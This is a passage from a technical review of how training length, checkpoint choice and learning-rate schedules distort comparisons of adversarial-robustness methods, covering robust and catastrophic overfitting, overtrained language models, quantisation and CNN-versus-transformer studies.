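TRADES is ahead of PGD training by 0.8 points at the end of training, but behind it by 1.8 points when the best checkpoints are compared. The TRADES error of 45.0% is higher than the published 43.4% partly because Rice and colleagues used a slightly stronger version of the attack. Against the attack from the TRADES code, early-stopped PGD training has an error of 42.3%, which is 1.1 points better than the published TRADES result.

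These small differences don't show which method is better, because the methods also used different weight decays. The table does show that the 8-point lead came from comparing one method's early checkpoint with the other's last one.

Rice and colleagues concluded more broadly that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. That conclusion is slightly too strong for TRADES, which still led PGD training by about 2 points when Pang and colleagues gave both methods the same weight decay.

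### Attempts to remove robust overfitting

The choice of checkpoint would matter much less if some change to training kept robust accuracy from falling. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies on a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, and none did as well as early stopping, which gave a robust error of 46.9%. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gave 48.8% at the end of training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Penalties on the size of the weights gave 53% or more.

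The best checkpoints from these runs had errors between 46.3% and 48.6%, so the remedies hardly improved the network's best performance. Cutout and mixup mainly reduced the later decline. A paper that adds such a remedy to PGD training and compares last checkpoints may therefore report a gain of several points that early stopping alone would have given.

Extra data helped more. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%, but the error over the last five epochs averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. They attributed most of this gap to erratic swings between epochs and found no severe robust overfitting. With such swings, stopping an epoch earlier or later could change the score more than switching methods would.

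Some newer recipes use images from generative models and train for much longer. In 200 ordinary epochs on CIFAR-10, a network processes 10 million images, seeing each training image 200 times. If it draws instead from a pool of one million generated images, it sees each about 10 times and has less opportunity to memorise any of them, so overfitting should start later. But a run ten times as long would raise the count to about 100. A large pool therefore doesn't guarantee that the last checkpoint is the best, and researchers still need to track robust accuracy on unseen images throughout the run.

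Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting and how to fix it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training. The paper cites evidence that networks memorise non-robust examples and converge to weights where small changes raise the loss sharply, and it describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

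*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In the standard formulation, the attack tries to maximise the same loss that the network is trained to minimise. The proposed alternative gives the attack an objective based on the margin between the correct class and the others. In its experiments, this eliminates robust overfitting, although other passages describe it only as mitigated. If the result holds across datasets and training lengths, final checkpoints of models trained this way will be safer to compare, but this wouldn't help with comparisons that include PGD training or TRADES.

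### Which checkpoint to test

Testing the last checkpoint involves no selection, so a lucky choice of checkpoint can't inflate the score, but it favours any method whose training recipe ends near its peak performance. In the TRADES code, for example, the last checkpoint comes one epoch after the learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran the same schedule for its full 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that cut had the best test performance. Testing every method at its last checkpoint can therefore still mean comparing an early-stopped model with an overfitted one.

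A fairer rule is to hold back some training images and keep the checkpoint that does best on them under attack. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint they chose this way, without using the test images, had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. Checking a checkpoint this way adds little computation, since attacking 1,000 images takes about 2% of the work of an epoch of adversarial training.

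This may seem surprising, because a score from 1,000 images is imprecise. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.469 \times 0.531}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. But every checkpoint faces the same 1,000 images, so an unusually hard set raises all the errors together and has less effect on which checkpoint comes out ahead. Robust overfitting also often costs far more than 1.6 points, which makes a badly overfitted checkpoint easy to spot. For ranking two methods that differ by a point, 1,000 images would be too few.

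The validation score of the chosen checkpoint is biased upwards and shouldn't appear as the result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 53%, and each validation score varies independently with a standard error of 1.6 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 55.4%, which overstates it by 2.4 points. If half of the variance is common to all the checkpoints because they are evaluated on the same images, the bias falls to 1.7 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint on separate test images removes the bias.

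Many papers choose the checkpoint with the best test score, which inflates the accuracy they report. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error is 0.5 points, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints would gain between 0.5 and 0.8 points under the same assumptions. That gain is much smaller than an 8-point decline, but it is as large as many published gaps between methods. Choosing this way also favours methods that have more checkpoints or whose accuracy varies more between epochs.

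Some of those swings are real. In the run with extra data, the checkpoint at 40.2% beat its neighbours by far more than sampling error could explain. A user could find such a checkpoint with a validation set, but would get one only by luck under the last-checkpoint rule.

A researcher can also avoid picking any one checkpoint by averaging the weights over time. After each update, the averaged weights change by

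$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

where θ stands for the current weights. With these numbers the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or two to three epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. This smooths out swings between epochs. It can't undo a decline that lasts for 50 epochs, because by then every set of weights in the average comes from an overfitted network. Averaging can also improve robustness in its own right, so a comparison in which only the new method uses it will credit the method with the effect of the averaging.

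Researchers should choose checkpoints by the same rule for every method, and test them with an attack strong enough to expose the failures they want to avoid. A weak attack can lead them to pick the worst checkpoint of the run, as happens in single-step adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step training saves computation by replacing the ten small steps of PGD with one large step. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, changes every colour value by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

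$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. It classified 85.2% of clean test images correctly, but none under a 50-step PGD attack. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a network whose accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A researcher who used FGSM to choose the checkpoint would have picked a network with no robustness to PGD.

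FGSM's single step finds the most damaging alteration only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line from the clean image to the edge of the permitted range. Training lowers the loss at the points where FGSM lands, but it can do this by bending the loss surface so that the step jumps over more damaging alterations. To measure the bending, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

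*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller perturbation should be easier to withstand. The paper describes this as overfitting to particular step sizes.

Catastrophic and robust overfitting call for different checks:

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
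|---|---|---|
| Training methods affected | Single-step and multi-step | Mostly single-step |
| Speed | Gradual, over many epochs | Often within one epoch |
| Loss of robust accuracy | Usually several points | Nearly all of it |
| How to detect it | Attack unseen images | Use a stronger attack, even on training images |

Wong and colleagues detected collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. Stopping training when collapse was detected preserved some robustness. Plain FGSM training reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% on clean images. These runs ended about two thirds of the way through the schedule, while the learning rate was still more than half its peak, so the networks missed the small final steps that usually improve accuracy. Early stopping therefore worked less well for collapse than for robust overfitting.

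### How a short run can hide a collapse

Wong and colleagues proposed preventing the collapse by starting each FGSM step from a random point within the permitted range. With a step of 10/255, the final network reached 46.1% accuracy under PGD after 30 epochs and 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.7% after 40 epochs and 69 minutes of seven-step PGD training.

They also trained each method for a range of epoch counts, fitting the learning-rate schedule to each length. Random-start FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD training needed only 10 epochs but took 17.5 minutes. FGSM is therefore better for reaching 45% as quickly as possible, while PGD training is better for someone who has an hour and wants the most robust network.

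Both results for random-start FGSM came from short runs. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, trained it with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch stepwise schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. The same method scored 46.1% on a 30-epoch schedule, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points over five runs. A reader could easily conclude from such consistent scores that the method is stable. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) also reports a fall to zero after about epoch 70.

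Training for only 30 epochs reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues show one 30-epoch run that collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. They also tested a successful run every 10 batches and found that it had collapsed too but recovered within a few batches. Testing once per epoch would have missed this. They conclude that the random start works by helping the network recover, and that recovery becomes less likely as training continues, especially at low learning rates.

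The short schedule also limits how robust the network can become. Some of the 25 long runs did not fail before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50, and their best checkpoints after it beat the 30-epoch version. Li and colleagues then added a safeguard that switches to ten-step PGD for a few batches whenever validation accuracy drops suddenly. This let them use the longer schedule with early stopping, and accuracy under PGD rose from 46.1% to 48.4%.

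Preventing collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that random-start FGSM training with a step of 10/255 eventually collapsed on a long stepwise schedule. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training. A 50-epoch run with a one-cycle schedule finished with a robust error of 53.2%, so there was no need to choose a checkpoint. Its length had the same effect as early stopping, but they warn that too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many bring robust overfitting back.

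Two other single-step methods have been more stable in long runs on CIFAR-10. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty that keeps nearby gradients pointing the same way. It didn't collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, though robust accuracy was slightly lower than after 30. N-FGSM, introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds stronger random noise before the step. On a long schedule it avoided collapse but showed robust overfitting, and its best checkpoint was only slightly better than the result of a short run. A comparison of N-FGSM with random-start FGSM at 30 epochs could therefore miss their most important difference, which is that only N-FGSM can train for longer without collapsing.

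A single-step method that survives a long run on CIFAR-10 can still fail on other data. Teymourian and colleagues trained N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.9%. Their own method, SORA, which adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss surface, reached 35.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with N-FGSM at 15.5% and SORA at 18.6%. A test of a single-step method should therefore include a long run on the dataset in question, with regular PGD checks.

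### Longer pre-training of language models

Longer training can also leave a model more fragile in a way that shows only when someone modifies it. Developers first pre-train a language model on a large amount of general text, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. They then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Robustness here means that the model keeps its existing abilities when its weights change, rather than when its inputs change.

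In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

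Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The OLMo-1B result alone isn't enough to conclude that the extra tokens caused it, because all the checkpoints came from one run and the later ones had a lower learning rate. To remove this confounder, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine learning rate schedule ending at zero. They then added random noise to the weights, and the same amount did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first the benefit of more pre-training outweighed the extra damage, but beyond some number of tokens the noisy models got worse with further pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

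They derive a similar result for a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise another direction in which to do damage, at a cost of 2dγ²σ. Here d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. Further training therefore helps only while

$$\sigma > 2d\gamma^2$$

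If the right-hand side is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds back 1, so it is worthwhile. Learning a feature of strength 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.16 and adds back 0.20, so the noisy network would do better without it. Larger changes to the weights raise the threshold and make overtraining begin earlier.

Fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate can delay the decline, but the model may then learn less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for performance on the new task, some, but not all, of the small models still got worse with more pre-training, either on that task or on general text. Among the larger models, fine-tuning OLMo-1B to work with images lowered its scores on some language tests as pre-training grew longer, but its score on the image task kept improving. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion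 tokens of pre-training. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune should therefore compare the candidates after fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

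## Choosing and tuning the learning-rate schedule

Most learning-rate schedules stretch or shrink to fit the planned length of training, so halving the number of epochs changes the learning rate at almost every update. The learning rate also affects robustness directly, and whether a higher rate helps or hurts depends on the method and the test.

### Short runs and interrupted runs

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training methods for language models, gives the learning rates for runs of one epoch and three epochs. In both, the rate climbs to 10⁻⁵ over the first 3% of updates and then falls in a straight line to zero:

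| Planned length | Rate at update 73 | Rate at the end of the first epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch (147 updates) | 5.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Three epochs | 8.59 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.85 × 10⁻⁶ |

Over the first epoch, the learning rates in the three-epoch run add up to about 1.6 times the total for the one-epoch run. A model taken from the longer run after one epoch has therefore taken larger steps, and it has not yet trained at the low rates that end the schedule. This makes it a poor guide to the result of a full one-epoch run.

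The difference is clearer with stepwise decay. If a run follows the 200-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 but stops at epoch 100, it trains only at a rate of 0.1. A 100-epoch run with its own schedule would cut the rate at epochs 50 and 75 and finish at 0.001. The interrupted run therefore misses the sharp fall in robust error that often follows the first cut.

Rice and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with TRADES on schedules of 100 and 200 epochs. Robust accuracy declined only on the 200-epoch schedule, but that schedule also produced a slightly better best checkpoint. Testing last checkpoints would therefore tend to favour the short schedule, while testing best checkpoints would favour the long one.

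### Rankings before and after the rate falls

Every batch of training data gives a slightly different gradient, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep jumping around a good solution without reaching it. A model with a single weight θ and loss θ²/2 shows the size of the effect. If each gradient contains random noise with variance s², the average loss eventually settles at

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta)}$$

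where η is the learning rate. With s = 1, this is 0.026 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of the loss that the noise causes.

This noise raises the loss of some methods more than others. Suppose that without noise method A would have a loss of 0.30 and method B a loss of 0.33, and that at the peak rate noise adds 0.10 to A's loss and 0.05 to B's. B then has the lower loss at the peak rate (0.38 against 0.40), but if cutting the rate tenfold also cuts the noise tenfold, A has the lower loss after the cut (0.31 against 0.335).

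Wen and colleagues saw such reversals when they compared optimisers for language models. The loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so they recommend comparing only final checkpoints. In adversarial training, robust overfitting may have made the final checkpoint less robust, so a workable substitute is to train each model for its full schedule and select checkpoints by the same rule.

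The peak learning rate also has to suit each method. In one comparison, the optimiser Soap beat Mars, but lost its lead when its learning rate was doubled from its best value. The best optimiser also changed with the length of training. Muon was best with up to four times the standard amount of data for a model's size, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

### Stepwise decay against smoother schedules

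Rice and colleagues compared five schedules for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the 18-layer ResNet. Stepwise decay, linear decay, cosine and one-cycle each ran for 200 epochs. The fifth schedule ran for 500 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it by 0.01 every 50 epochs.

Every smoother schedule had a worse best checkpoint than stepwise decay, and none prevented robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues conclude that a single abrupt cut in the learning rate performs best. A plausible reason is that an abrupt cut brings its whole benefit within a few epochs, before overfitting does much damage, whereas a gradual decline spreads the benefit over a period when overfitting is already under way.

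Unlike the other schedules, the one-cycle schedule produced its best checkpoint near the end of the run. A researcher who always tests the last checkpoint would therefore lose less with this schedule. But stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the last checkpoint worse.

This comparison is good evidence that the schedule matters, but weaker evidence that stepwise decay is always best. Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their test scores, which favours a schedule with a brief, sharp dip in error. They also ran a tuning search for stepwise decay only, in which they changed one setting at a time:

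| Setting changed | Values tried | Best robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100) | – | 46.7 |
| Epoch of the cut | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 47.4, 47.3, 46.9, 47.3 |
| Rate before the cut | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.4, 46.7, 48.7, 51.0 |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 46.0, 46.1, 47.8, 49.3 |

The results span 5 points, even though every run used the same method and was scored at its best checkpoint. That is more than the 1.8-point gap between PGD training and TRADES when Rice and colleagues compared best checkpoints. Rates that were too high did the most harm. The run with the lowest rate after the cut had the lowest error, so an even lower rate might do better, although the 0.7-point gain could be partly luck.

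### A ranking that survived a shorter schedule

Changing the schedule doesn't always change how methods rank. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, tested delayed adversarial training, which trains on clean images until the training loss levels off and then starts attacking them. This saves the computation that early attacks would need.

With a wide 28-layer ResNet and a 155-epoch schedule, Gupta and colleagues' method reached 49.7% accuracy under PGD-10 in 7.8 hours, while regular PGD training reached 48.5% in 14.7 hours. They then roughly halved the number of epochs and made the learning-rate cuts earlier to match. Their method was still ahead by almost 2 points, but the time it saved fell from 47% to 28%.

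They conclude that their results don't depend on the schedule, but they tested only one alternative, also stepwise, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The result was also less clear for their 50-layer ResNet, where the delayed method led by 41.1% to 41.0% after the full schedule but trailed by 41.6% to 42.3% when both methods stopped early. Gaps this small may be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the delayed method is about as robust as regular training and takes less time.

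The experiment also shows why a shorter schedule can require changes to the method. Delayed training did worse if the switch to attacked images came after the learning rate had dropped, because the smaller steps left the network less able to adapt. Gupta and colleagues therefore halved the switching epoch along with the rest of the schedule. Someone who shortened only the schedule could end up switching after the first drop and wrongly conclude that the method fails in short runs.

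### Opposite effects on transferred and query-based attacks

PGD needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, alters images to fool it, and hopes that the same images fool the target. A query-based attack instead sends altered images to the target and uses its outputs to improve the images.

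Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured how the learning rate affects resistance to both. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs with a cosine schedule, varying the peak rate from 0.0001 to 0.4 and averaging three runs at each setting. The networks had ordinary training, with no attacked images. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with default training settings, and the query-based one was Square Attack with 500 queries. Both had the usual limit of 8/255. Here are some of the results for a single network, in per cent:

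| Peak learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |

Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks, and higher rates improved robustness to query-based attacks. The paper's headline gains, up to 64% and 28% respectively, match its results for an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data. The ensemble's accuracy under transfer attack ranged from 2% at the highest rates to 66% at 0.001, and its accuracy under query-based attack ranged from 20% at 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1. The gains are therefore percentage-point differences between the worst and best rates in the search, not improvements over normal practice, and the default rate of 0.1 already gave the best accuracy under query-based attack.

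The same change in learning rate can reverse a ranking because it moves the transfer and query-based scores in opposite directions. Suppose one team trains the single network at 0.001 and another trains it at 0.1. The first team's network scores higher under transfer attack (31% to 0%) but lower under query-based attack (20% to 26%). If the teams had also used different defences, readers could easily credit the defences with a difference that came from the learning rate.

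Zimmer and Karame explain the contrast by smoothness, meaning how gradually the loss changes as the image changes. Training at a high rate tends to produce a smoother network. To see why this helps against queries, let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the size of the gradient and σ the curvature, which is low for a smooth network. A successful alteration δ must then satisfy approximately

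$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{g} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{g^3}$$

With c = 0.1 and g = 1, the attacker needs an alteration of at least 0.08 when σ is 1 and at least 0.02 when σ is 4. Higher curvature can therefore allow smaller attacks to succeed.

Smoothness makes a target model more vulnerable to transferred attacks, because surrogates are usually smooth too and their gradients point in similar directions to the target's. Zimmer and Karame found that the median cosine similarity between these gradients was about 0.25 for targets trained with high learning rates and approached zero at low rates.

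Part of this protection may come from the mismatch between the target and the surrogates, which were trained with default settings. An attacker who suspected that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way, and the altered images might then transfer better.

On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 20% but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%. Tuning also does not replace adversarial training. The best-tuned single CIFAR-10 network reached 51% accuracy under transfer attack and 30% under query attack, while an adversarially trained model reached about 69% and 68%. These experiments do not show whether the learning rate has the same opposite effects on adversarially trained networks.

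### When the learning rate makes PGD unreliable

A badly chosen rate can also distort the measurement of robustness. TRADES trains a network partly by pulling its predictions on clean and attacked images together, with a weight β that sets how strongly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer ResNets this way on CIFAR-100, using a constant learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 256 and a β of 3. Two runs that differed only in seed gave these accuracies, in per cent:

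| | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 24.4 | 20.3 | 24.3 |
| Unstable run | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

The unstable network leads by 4.3 points under PGD-10 but trails by 9.9 under AutoAttack. Its loss surface had become so jagged that following the gradient no longer led to adversarial perturbations, even though they existed, a problem called gradient masking. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found many of them.

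Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With batches of 128 and a β of 3, none of ten runs was unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, but all ten were unstable at 0.05 and at 0.1. Instability was rare at every learning rate with a β of 6 and universal with a β of 1. Smaller batches also made instability more likely.

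Lowering the learning rate during training may help, but it doesn't always prevent instability. With a batch size of 256 and a β of 3, none of three runs was unstable when the rate was cut at epochs 100 and 150, compared with seven of ten at a constant rate. Three runs are too few to be sure of this difference. With the same cuts but a β of 1, all three runs were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 4.8% under AutoAttack.

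The danger is smaller on CIFAR-10, where none of the six runs with a β of 3 or the six with a β of 6 was unstable. On harder datasets, a researcher who tunes TRADES by its PGD score may select the learning rates that cause gradient masking. AutoAttack would expose the mistake in the final test, but by then the search has chosen a bad model. Running Square Attack on the validation images during tuning prevents this.

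The effect of a higher learning rate on robustness can depend on the training method. Zimmer and Karame found that higher learning rates made ordinary networks more resistant to Square Attack but made networks trained with TRADES more likely to collapse under the same attack.

### Spurious correlations

Large learning rates can also help a network ignore spurious correlations, which are misleading patterns in its training data. For example, if most training photographs of camels show a desert, a network may learn to associate sand with camels and label a cow on a beach as a camel.

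In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues compared learning rates on several datasets in which an easy feature usually predicts the label during training but not in the test. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in 97.5% of training images, so a network can do well in training without learning the digits' shapes. Networks trained at higher rates relied more on shape and were more accurate on test images where colour did not predict the label. The pattern held across datasets, networks and optimisers. Networks trained at higher rates also kept more of their accuracy after some of their neurons were removed.

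Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to the few training images where the easy feature is misleading. At high learning rates, networks make confident mistakes on these images. These mistakes produce a large loss, which gives the images more influence over the weights.

A new method for avoiding spurious correlations could therefore look better than it is if the baseline's learning rate is too low. Raising that rate might give much of the same benefit.

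### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation rounds a trained model's weights to a small set of values to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. A model is robust to quantisation if its loss rises little after rounding. For instance, if the loss rises from 2.50 to 2.60, the relative error is 4%.

Earlier studies concluded that models become harder to quantise as they train on more data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that these studies mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. They examined checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model whose learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens before falling. After an early rise, quantisation error stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant, then jumped as the rate fell.

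To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data, they trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and started a separate decay at each of several points in training. The resulting models had seen between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, yet their quantisation errors were similar. With cosine schedules, error grew with the amount of data, as the earlier studies had found. The apparent effect of more data therefore depended on the schedule.

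This may also partly explain why Springer and colleagues found that small models were more sensitive to noise after longer pre-training, since their longer cosine runs spent more updates at very low learning rates.

Higher peak learning rates also reduced quantisation error. Models with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before quantisation, but the model with the higher peak did better afterwards.

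In another experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights of several checkpoints. The averaged model had a higher loss than models trained with a decaying rate at full precision, but a lower loss than any of them after quantisation to 3 bits.

One recommendation is to compare checkpoints only after the learning rate has decayed. Otherwise, a model partway through training can appear more robust to quantisation than a finished one only because its learning rate is still high.

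### Retuning the rate for each method and length

The following procedure gives each method a suitable learning rate at each training length. It adapts the search that Wen and colleagues used for optimisers and adds checks for robustness.

1. Choose at least two training lengths and write a complete schedule for each. Scale the warm-up, the cuts and any switching points in the method to the length.
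2. For each method and length, try the same number of peak rates, spaced by factors of two around the published value, such as 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range for every method.
3. Let every run finish its schedule, then apply one checkpoint rule to all of them. Score the checkpoints on validation images using both PGD and Square Attack, and reject rates where PGD gives a much higher accuracy. If the final test includes transferred attacks, corrupted images or quantisation, include those in validation too.
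4. Starting from the best peak rate, vary the rate after the cut, the timing of the cut, the weight decay and the batch size one at a time. Keep a change only if it improves the score by more than reruns with new seeds typically vary. Repeat until nothing helps, and recheck the peak rate after changing the batch size.
5. Retrain the chosen recipes with new seeds and test them once on the test images. Also train each method at half and twice its chosen rate, to find out whether its lead depends on precise tuning.

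Researchers should tune the learning-rate schedule in the code that will produce the final results. Wen and colleagues give the example of the optimiser Sophia. Its inventors tuned the baseline's peak learning rate properly, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered the baseline's best rate. In Wen and colleagues' own setup, Sophia offered no significant speedup for models under 500 million parameters.

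With two methods, two lengths and five peak rates, the second step alone takes 20 runs. Sharing early training between runs can reduce the computation. For example, a schedule might hold the rate constant for the first 80% of a run and lower it over the rest. Separate runs of 50, 100 and 200 epochs would take 350 epochs in total. A researcher could instead train once at the constant rate for 160 epochs and start separate decays at epochs 40, 80 and 160, which takes 230 epochs in total. But the three resulting models don't count as independent runs, because they share their early training.

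For lengths that are too expensive to search, Wen and colleagues predicted good settings from smaller experiments. They fitted each sensitive setting h to the formula

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and α, β, A and B are constants estimated from 12 combinations of model size and data. When they checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the loss was within 0.003 of the best they found. Whether the formula works for adversarial training is an open question, so anyone using it there should test at least the predicted rate, half of it and double it at the full length.

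## Comparing architectures and methods for shifted data under a common recipe

A common recipe is hard to define when network architectures differ so much that a recipe that suits one makes another fail to train. It is also hard to define when the test data come from a source missing from the training data, because researchers then have no matching validation images to tune with.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

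A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them through self-attention. Several early studies found transformers more robust. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies had compared networks of very different sizes, or had trained them on different data and for different numbers of epochs.

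One study compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. Both were trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs and reached almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent with stepwise learning-rate decay. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser, a cosine schedule and three augmentations (random changes to the training images): RandAug, which distorts images, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another.

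Bai and colleagues then gave ResNet-50 various parts of the transformer's set-up. The middle column shows its best result on each test:

| Test | ResNet-50, usual set-up | ResNet-50, best variant | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training (%) | 26.4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Accuracy under patch attack (%) | 19.7 | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A, unusually hard photographs (%) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
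| Corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, with altered textures (%) | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

The transformer's advantage disappeared on both attacks. On the patch attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches, the advantage had come from the training recipe, and CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%.

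The AutoAttack gap instead closed because Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU, ResNet-50's activation function, with GELU, the smoother one that transformers use. They count this as part of the transformer's recipe, but it changes the network itself. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and the transformer's augmentation made it very unstable.

On shifted data, the transformer, DeiT-S, stayed ahead of ResNet-50, and Bai and colleagues concluded that differences in recipe were not the main cause. Their results suggest that recipe still mattered a good deal, since the best ResNet-50 recipe closed 57% of the gap on ImageNet-C, 53% on Stylized-ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-A. They chose that recipe by its scores on these same tests, which favours ResNet-50, yet ResNet-50 still scored lower than DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs didn't close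 the gap either.

### Whether a shared recipe handicaps one architecture

In adversarial training, the choice of shared recipe can strongly affect the comparison. When each network used its own recipe, DeiT-S led the unmodified ResNet-50 by 40.3% to 32.3% under a 100-step PGD attack. When DeiT-S was trained with the convolutional recipe, its accuracy fell to 31.9%, about equal to ResNet-50's. Training ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's recipe gave no usable comparison because ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW.

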